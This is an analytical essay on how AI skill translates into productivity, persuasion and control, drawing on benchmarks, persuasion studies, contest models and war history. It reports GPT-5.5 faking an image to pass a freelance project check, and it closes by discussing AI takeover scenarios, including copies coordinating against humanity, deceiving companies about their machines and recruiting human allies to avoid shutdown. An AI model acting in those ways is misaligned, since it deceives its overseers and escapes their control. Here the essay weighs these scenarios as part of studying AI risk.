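Some of the drop after the first row may simply mean that AI writes longer code. But releases, which are the versions users can install, rose by only 30% while commits rose by 180%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. A standard form of this is

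Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a is the weight on X. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate of 0.25 is low, and makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same. Doubling X then raises Y by 21%, multiplying X by ten raises Y by 26%, and an unlimited supply of X would still raise Y by only 26%. Developers could gain more by moving the time they save on coding into review and release.

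The researchers also counted new applications in four marketplaces. The number had risen sharply since mid-2025 in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the marketplaces, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The new applications may be worse, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, where gains could be larger.

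Software releases were becoming more frequent before modern AI coding tools existed, so AI can't explain all of the increase. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after the launch of ChatGPT had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages created in 2014. But the figure had reached 10 by 2019.

### Tests of whole paid projects

Some clients don't need a programmer if an AI agent can do the entire job. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can do this on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the work a paid professional delivered.

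The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects when the test began in October 2025. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Progress was much faster than the developer studies would suggest. But these models still often fail at programming projects despite their excellent coding scores, and the test leaves out client conversations and jobs that last for months.

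An agent that can complete a project may still cost more than a person. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests in July 2026 that allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 a project. Half of the projects had cost clients $200 or less. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, so if it had spent its full budget each time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the figure would be about $360. The real costs were lower because most projects finished within the budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results.

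The agents did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones, so a time horizon would describe their performance poorly. They still failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music.

Even a near-perfect score would not mean that AI could replace the freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. Epoch's tests on its own staff's work require more context. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on those tests, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

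### Revenue per index point

Revenue provides the best evidence for large returns to skill, because customers are spending their own money. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, observed in August 2026 that AI developers' revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. If R₀ is revenue at some starting score and I is the number of points gained since then, this means

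R = R₀ × 10^(I/15)

Fifteen points also correspond to a time horizon about eight to ten times as long, so revenue has grown roughly in proportion to the length of the tasks that models can complete. If value grew super-exponentially with intelligence, as Sam Altman claims, each 15 points would multiply revenue by more than the previous 15 did.

We can't infer from this observation how much revenue a gain in skill causes. The best models have gained about 14 points a year, so saying that revenue grows tenfold per 15 points is almost the same as saying that it grows tenfold every 13 months. Anything else that rose steadily over the same period, such as the number of AI chips in use, would fit revenue growth about as well. Revenue also contributes to skill, because it pays for the computing that produces better models.

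Revenue is the price of each task multiplied by the number of tasks sold, and both depend on more than skill. If a developer cut its price to 15% of what it was, in line with the fall in cost from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol, it would have to sell nearly seven times as many tasks to earn the same revenue. It could do so only if customers had enough uses for the model and the developer had enough computing capacity to serve them.

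A company's revenue also grows when it takes customers from a rival. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributed the apparent acceleration in AI revenue in spring 2026 to Anthropic, and expected the company's growth to slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. We therefore can't use the formula to predict what a developer would earn from a 15-point lead over its rivals. It might earn more than ten times as much as they do if customers wanted only the best model, or far less than that if the second-best was good enough.

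### Automating review as well

Many AI developers would reply that the bottlenecks are temporary. In the Amdahl table, automating testing and review as well as coding raises the maximum speed-up from 1.7 to 5. This automation can happen quickly. At the company described by He et al., AI reviewers went from covering 19% of pull requests to 84% without an obvious loss of quality.

But easier review can attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that in projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, pull requests from people merged faster when Copilot reviewed them. People submitted more pull requests at first, then fewer than in comparable projects, while bots submitted more and larger changes. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones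 became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that using AI for review doesn't remove this problem. Between 13% and 23% of the developers it surveyed let AI write review comments without supervision.

AI reviewers can also miss flaws that a client would notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with human judges on older AI models. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to detect the fake, and AI agents are still weak at operating such programs. The automated judge ranked the AI models correctly, so it could help a developer choose between them even though it can't yet safely replace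 a human reviewer.

Even if AI eventually handles every stage of work inside a company, growth in the use of its products will still depend on people outside it. Demirer and colleagues found that developers released more new applications across the marketplaces they studied, but found no rise in the applications' total use, as measured by ratings and downloads.

### How much has Anthropic accelerated its own research?

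These bottlenecks are most likely to ease at AI companies, whose staff have the newest models and a strong incentive to use them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used several economic models to estimate what this increase implies for research. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output if each line of code is worth as much as before, though others at METR disagree.

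One reader, replying to Kwa on the forum LessWrong, considers a strict bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If the other work used to take half the time, research and the amount of useful code could at most double. If the amount of code grew eightfold, most of the extra code would then be useless. If the bottleneck is looser, researchers may be using code in place of other work, for example by testing ideas they would once have rejected after some thought. Another reader's team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

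METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, both numbers could be right if AI made about half the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. But METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

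The figure of 1.9 may be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster.

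Anthropic's estimate is almost the same, but its conclusion sounds different. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, as thezvi quotes it, the company estimated an acceleration of 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and said it did not believe that using the model internally had doubled its rate of progress. A twofold acceleration is a threshold in its safety policy. The figures are self-reported, and they don't establish whether Anthropic had reached it, since 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of its data gave a factor of 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

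## Does greater skill bring influence over people and institutions?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems and skilled people try to change other people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 online participants. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

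### AI against expert persuaders

| Persuader | Number | Points gained, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual human's estimated effect was as large as the AI average. Among participants who opposed the proposal at first, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human was from.

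For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked much better. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and spent about 95 seconds writing each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied within a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

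This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

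The last experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and the AI 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

### What more computing adds

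In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The study estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added 1.59 points of attitude change. At that rate, a model would need about 5,100 times as much computing to gain 5.9 points, the AI's lead over the professional canvassers in the 2026 study.

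Even this slow rate may not hold for the most advanced models. Among models that companies had refined with their own methods, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points, and the true gain could have been zero. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With it, a model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. People who can't afford the largest models may therefore still be able to use a persuasive one. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average.

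The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims.

### From a changed answer to lasting influence

Most of the measured persuasive effect fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again about proposals they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

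A campaign must also get people to talk. Suppose it writes to a million voters, 2% of them agree to a long conversation, and each lasting point of attitude change wins one vote per hundred conversations. After ten months, the AI's 1.9 points would yield 380 votes and the human persuaders' 0.4 points would yield 80. If 4% of voters agreed to talk, both numbers would double. Getting more people to talk can therefore add as many votes as a large gain in persuasive skill.

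The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers, and voters who would never volunteer for such a conversation may react differently. The persuaders were strangers who could communicate only in writing. A friend or family doctor might have more influence than any of them, and a politician or professional negotiator might do better than a debater.

These averages leave out AI's advantage in scale. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33, and a canvasser could hold only four an hour. Copies of an AI model can talk to thousands of people at once and return to them every month, although nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

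If rival campaigns all use the same models, much of their advantage may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the models' developers could then have the most influence, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

### Persuading people to act against their own interest

Along with their prediction about forecasting geopolitical events, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman express a similar doubt in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that an advantage in intelligence brings diminishing returns, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone.

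The 2026 study includes trained humans, but it doesn't test this prediction. Participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer. Giving away part of a bonus costs them a little money, but someone who cares about children may be glad to do it. A real test would measure how often people hand over savings or break a rule that protects them, but researchers could hardly run one without harming someone.

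The study does weaken one reason for believing the prediction, which is that expert humans are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. If that were true, AI could not have beaten them so clearly, even when little was at stake. But people may examine claims much more carefully when they have something to lose, and a long list of facts might then help less.

### Are the most influential people the most able?

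Much influence over institutions comes from holding a position, such as running a company or sitting in parliament. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, so researchers can check how the men who later reached such positions scored at 18.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) studied 1.3 million Swedish men, including 26,000 who ran companies. It combined cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability (traits such as emotional stability) and height into one measure. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on this measure. The top 5% of the sample contains about 65,000 men, far more than there are large companies to run. An earlier version of the paper reported that chief executives of large companies were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that the traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between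 their pay and the population's. The researchers concluded that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but aren't sufficient.

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, examined all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. They describe the country as an "inclusive meritocracy", where politicians are competent and broadly representative. The table uses their figures for men, as reproduced by Barak and Edelman. The test is scored from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

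| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

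Politicians and executives score well above average, but doctors score higher than either. Within the same type of job, though, people with more responsibility score higher. Members of parliament outscore mayors, and heads of large companies outscore heads of small ones.

The evidence on top earners is disputed. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, it levelled off at one standard deviation above the population average, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. A University of Amsterdam (2023) summary of the research quotes the suggestion that luck and family background probably play a large part at the top.

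In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö compared military test scores with earnings at ages 35 to 45 for several hundred thousand men in Finland. He found that ability rose faster with pay near the top, with no such plateau. He and two colleagues later found a similar result for Norway. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners in the two countries scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners.

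Terviö could not explain why Sweden's results differed, but he suggested that the countries might separate wages from investment income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden might not have taken the test seriously. The studies still roughly agree about how able top earners are. Even in Finland, only 29% of the top 1% of earners had scored in the highest of the test's nine categories.

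### What averages within the human range can hide

Range restriction can make ability look less important than it is. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, and it gets weaker when we look only at people who are similar in one of them. If the correlation is r in the whole population, and the spread of ability in a selected group is a fraction u of the population's, the correlation within the group is typically

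r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If ability has a correlation of 0.5 with success in the whole population, and a company considers only candidates whose abilities vary half as much, the correlation among the candidates is 0.28. Ability then accounts for only about 8% of the variation in success among the candidates, compared with 25% in the population, even though an extra point of ability helps each person equally in both groups.

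Executives' average score can also be only modestly high even if a man's score has a large effect on his chance of becoming one. Suppose the scores of large-company executives have the same bell-shaped spread as the population's, but an average 0.85 standard deviations higher. The chance of becoming such an executive is then proportional to e^(0.85x), where x is the number of standard deviations by which a man's score exceeds the population average. A man two standard deviations above that average is 5.5 times as likely to become one as a man with an average score.

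Ability also affects which careers people choose. Many of the most able students go into medicine, so the number who enter parliament is a poor measure of how well such students would do if they ran. If men with very high scores sought executive jobs half as often as average men, their advantage in this example would be 11 to 1 among those who tried.

We can't infer from any of this what would happen far above the human range. Suppose the standard deviation of executives' scores is 0.8 times the population's. A man two standard deviations above average is then 4.6 times as likely as an average man to become an executive, which is close to the first estimate. But at six standard deviations, he is 164 times as likely under the first estimate and about one-ninth as likely under the second. Nobody in the data has such a score, so we can't use the data to determine which estimate is right.

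The tests also don't distinguish between men who scored more than about 1.75 standard deviations above average, since all of them fall into the top category of a nine-point scale. The men differed in ability, but none could copy himself or write 294 words in a second.

### Patel on authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that people confuse intelligence with power. A common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas. By that definition, Patel says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, he says, "physicists are not running the world", and the most powerful people don't have the most of it.

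Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump can direct a government because hundreds of millions of people accept it as legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Patel accepts that an AI system could have a politician's skills and drives, but he argues that training a system to write code or do science, as companies do now, doesn't necessarily give it those skills.

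The absence of physicists from high office is weak evidence for this view, because few physicists seek office. One of Patel's readers asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten more IQ points. Ability may matter a great deal even if charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks also matter.

Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Patel explains this by arguing that much of the benefit of ability goes to other people, because more able societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

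A simple model shows how both correlations could arise. Suppose

log(income) = a × own ability + b × average ability in the country

One extra point of ability adds *a* to the logarithm of income when we compare two people in the same country, and *a* + *b* when we compare two countries. When *b* is large, most of the benefit of a person's ability goes to others.

However, a stronger correlation between countries doesn't prove that b is large. Averaging over millions of people cancels out most individual luck, so the correlation would be stronger for countries than for individuals even if b were zero. We also need to compare how much income changes with each test-score point among countries and among individuals. That comparison could still mislead, because rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores.

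### Skill that acquires authority, and copies that act as a group

The strongest reply to Patel is that a skilled actor can acquire authority. Politicians win office by persuading voters and allies, and managers win promotion by impressing their superiors. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that much of what people call charm is a kind of social intelligence. Its title refers to a hacker's method of turning limited access to a computer into full control. An AI adviser could similarly gain influence if its advice were good enough that officials came to approve whatever it proposed.

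The persuasion experiments give this reply some support, since the AI models outperformed experts at a skill that politicians use. But winning office takes years of repeated contact with people who can check whether a promise was kept. Participants in the experiments could not reliably tell true claims from false ones, but they never had to rely on the persuader again. An AI system that won people over with false claims might lose their trust once the results became clear.

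Patel's view of groups also gives a reason to expect AI to become powerful. Another of his readers points out that a single AI system can already act as a group because it can copy itself and pass on its memories, while people need years to train a colleague and can never share everything they know. If the benefits of ability come mainly from able people working together, a million copies of an able system could gain far more power than one brilliant individual.

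Copies may work together less well than you would expect from their number. They are likely to share blind spots, so if one copy misses a mistake, the others may miss it too. A person who can deceive one copy may be able to deceive them all with the same trick.

Cooperation among AI copies also wouldn't give them authority over people. A president's orders have force because officials, soldiers and voters accept them, and no number of copies agreeing with each other would make a human official obey. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". Such a firm could pay people to cooperate even if they didn't trust it or think it had any right to give orders.

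## When does a margin in skill decide who holds resources and control?

Patel's automated firm would have to win customers, contracts and lawsuits from rivals that might have far more money. Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the resources both sides put in. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides put in x and y, the first side wins with probability

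p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m describes how much an advantage in resources matters. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applies such formulas to wars, elections, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry.

### Skill as a multiplier of resources

When m is 1, Tullock's formula is the Bradley–Terry model with resources in place of strength. Fogelson and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry model to a lottery in which a player's strength is the number of tickets it holds. In Tullock's formula, each unit of resources then counts as one ticket, or as more than one for a more skilled side.

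Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a version that gives each side such a multiplier. If only the first side has one, and we call it a, then

p = a x^m / (a x^m + y^m)

With equal resources, the odds in the first side's favour are a to 1, so an Elo lead of d points in this kind of contest corresponds to a = 10^(d/400). The two sides have an even chance when y/x = a^(1/m). If m is 1, a side with $1 million and a 400-point lead has an even chance against a rival with $10 million.

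| Exponent m | Chance of winning with twice the resources and equal skill | Shortage that a 400-point lead offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 100-fold |
| 1 | 67% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 80% | 3.2-fold |
| 3 | 89% | 2.2-fold |

Jia and colleagues interpret the exponent m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the result is nearly random, and when m is very large, the side that puts in more almost always wins. Because m differs between kinds of contest, we can't tell from a rating alone how large a shortage it offsets.

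The formula also assumes that skill is worth the same at every level of resources, but in odds chess an extra knight is worth much more to a master than to a child.

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

The difference version is the Elo formula with resources in place of ratings, and k sets how much each unit counts. A side with 1,000 units against 900 has the same chance of winning as a side with 100 units against none. Hirshleifer thinks Tullock's version suits an open battlefield where both sides have full information, while the difference version suits conflicts in which the losers can hide and the winners get tired or distracted.

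In the difference version, a side that puts in nothing still keeps something, so it may be better off giving up. Hirshleifer gives an example with k at 0.04 in which two equally skilled sides value the prize at 400 and 100. Because the first side values the prize more, it puts in about 66 units and gets 93% of the prize, while the second puts in none and gets 7%.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle between two forces whose members can all fire at each other. Let x and y be the numbers still fighting, and let a and b be the rates at which each member of the first and second force disables opponents. Then

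dx/dt = −b y and dy/dt = −a x

Dividing one equation by the other gives a x dx = b y dy, so a x² − b y² stays constant throughout the battle. The first side wins if a x² starts out larger than b y². Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets. A side with a third of its opponent's numbers therefore needs nine times the quality to match it.

The law changes if soldiers can only fight one against one, as in a narrow pass. A side outnumbered three to one then needs soldiers only three times as good to match its enemy.

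A small force that is skilled at choosing when and where to fight can also divide the enemy, which reduces the fighting quality it needs. Suppose 100 soldiers face 300, each of the 100 is three times as effective as an opponent, and an army's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its size. If the 100 meet all 300 at once, they lose, because their strength is 3 × 100² = 30,000 against 300² = 90,000. If they meet three groups of 100 one at a time, each group takes 10,000 from their strength, so they fight the whole enemy army to a draw. In this example, dividing the enemy helps the smaller force as much as tripling its effectiveness would.

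Lanchester's model leaves no room for luck. Hirshleifer points out that it is what Tullock's formula becomes as m grows without limit.

### Skill and technology in the 1991 Gulf War

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the value of a skill margin depends on the weapons both sides have. He tries to explain why a coalition of 795,000 troops lost only 240 in driving Iraq's army out of Kuwait, or fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been at least three times too high.

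In one battle, known as 73 Easting, an American force attacked a larger Iraqi brigade in prepared positions. The Iraqis destroyed one of the attackers' 68 armoured vehicles and lost 113 of their own. If all 113 had fought at once, Lanchester's law would imply that each American vehicle was about 95 times as effective as an Iraqi one. (One more American loss to Iraqi fire would have halved that figure.)

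Better equipment alone can't explain the low losses against Iraq. The US Marines, who had tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had modern ones. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a unit simulating the Soviet-designed tanks that Iraq used almost always beat American units with modern tanks. Better soldiers alone can't explain the low losses either, since earlier armies with large advantages in skill had suffered at least ten times the losses.

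Biddle argues that the new technology made old mistakes far more damaging. Iraqi crews parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which American gunners could see from thousands of metres away and shoot straight through. Digging the tanks in below ground level would have hidden and protected them. After weeks of bombing, crews had also learned to shelter away from their vehicles, and their outposts failed to warn them of the ground attack, so many of the tanks were probably empty or only partly manned when it came.

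If Biddle is right, the multiplier a in the contest formula can grow when a new weapon arrives, even if nobody has become more skilled, and shrink when the opponent stops making mistakes. An AI system's advantage over careless defenders could therefore be a poor guide to its advantage over careful ones.

The evidence comes mainly from one war, and Biddle concedes that differences in skill are hard to measure precisely. He later developed the idea into a general theory in his book *Military Power*. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review, the book treats how an army uses its forces as more important than technology or numbers.

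Even such a one-sided victory brought limited control. Iraq's army left Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years.

### Many small contests or one large one

A small margin in skill can decide who ends up with everything if the two sides compete often enough. In the standard model, called the gambler's ruin, two sides hold N units of resources between them and compete for one unit at a time until one side has nothing left. The first side wins each contest with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p.

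Let P_i be its chance of ending with everything when it holds i units. After the next contest it will hold either i + 1 or i − 1, so P_i = p P_(i+1) + q P_(i−1). Rearranging this shows that each extra unit raises the chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it did. Adding up these steps gives

P_i = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

When two sides compete for one unit at a time until one holds all 100, a side that starts with 10 units and has no edge ends with everything 10% of the time. If it wins 55% of the contests, which is an Elo lead of only 35 points, that chance rises to 87%. The rival's wealth hardly matters. The chance would still be 87% if the rival started with 9,990 units instead of 90, because the main danger is an early run of losses. A small edge compounds in the same way for a forecaster, who becomes rich after enough bets.

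The size of the stakes matters much more. If each contest is for ten units, losing the first contest ruins the smaller side, and its chance of ending with everything falls to 21%. Ten one-unit contests amount to one ten-unit contest if they depend on the same piece of software and a single flaw would lose them all. The number and independence of the contests therefore matter as much as the margin in skill.

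The richer side also gets no help from its wealth in any single contest, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. We can drop it by using Tullock's formula with m = 1 for each contest, so that the odds of winning the next unit depend on what both sides currently hold.

| Elo lead of the side that starts with 10 of 100 units | Chance of ending with everything, if wealth doesn't affect each contest | Chance if it does |
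|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | almost 0% |
| 35 | 87% | almost 0% |
| 280 | almost 100% | 2% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 59% |
| 520 | almost 100% | 98% |

In the last column, the smaller side needs enough skill from the start to roughly offset its ninefold shortage of resources. With less skill than that it almost always loses, and with slightly more it almost always wins. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a rich opponent can use all its resources in each contest. A large company can't easily do this against a trader who makes thousands of small deals, but an army can do it against a single building.

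### Barak and Edelman on long-range plans

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it would have much advantage in strategy that spans years, because even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb when predicting far enough ahead. They compare an AI adviser, which suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable, with an AI chief executive, whose strategy nobody else can understand or check until it has run its course. They see little evidence that such a chief executive would be worth following.

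They also argue that the real contest is between an AI system with long-term goals and people who have AI tools of their own. Such tools could write code, find security holes or design products without having long-term goals.

The gambler's ruin weakens the first argument, because a side that wins 55% of short contests will probably end up with everything even if it never plans beyond the next one. But it strengthens the second argument, because if people's AI tools are just as good at the short contests, the edge disappears and the smaller side's chance of ending up with everything falls back to 10%.

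Barak and Edelman's argument therefore depends on people having access to equally good tools that they can trust. They acknowledge in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess engine used to beat engines playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If the same happens in other fields, people might be able to keep control of such a partnership only by accepting worse decisions.

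### Karnofsky on numbers

The writer Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more skilled than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that a company trains the first system able to do any job a person can do from a computer. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so by his estimate the company could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. That number is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware.

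In Tullock's formula, the copies count as resources. If skill is equal and m = 1, a side with 5% to 10% of its opponent's numbers has a 5% to 9% chance of winning. Under Lanchester's law, it has no chance. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the number of copies growing. If it doubled every year, it would match the human workforce in three to four and a half years.

The outcome depends even more on coordination. Critics expect a balance of power, because many companies and governments would have AI systems. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if all the systems shared an interest in working together against people, since only the totals on each side would matter. But it is a large assumption that they would all join in. Suppose the AI copies equal the human workforce in number and skill. If all of them turn against people, they have an even chance of winning, but if half of them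 side with people, the rest are outnumbered three to one and their chance falls to 25%.

The copies would also need somewhere safe to run, since people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or deceive a company about what its own machines were doing. Both would require skills that matter more at that stage than the number of copies.

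### Small forces that conquered large ones

Tiny forces have sometimes taken over large regions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, drew on three cases in his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He was responding to the idea that an AI system starting in one laboratory would need almost godlike abilities to overpower the rest of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and brought down the Aztec Empire. Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Incas in the 1530s. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean and took control of much of its trade.

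The conquerors had better technology, but it didn't make them invincible. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth, and Cortés's army was nearly destroyed several times. Kokotajlo thinks they succeeded because conquest is largely diplomacy. Each victory brought new allies, whom they used in the next battle, so they never had to defeat everyone at once.

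One objection is that the Europeans won mostly because of disease. The historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond stressed the effects of smallpox and other diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases for centuries. In the Americas its effect is harder to judge. An epidemic that kills a tenth of a population may weaken an empire by much more than a tenth if the dead include its ruler and his heirs fight over the succession, as happened to the Incas shortly before Pizarro arrived.

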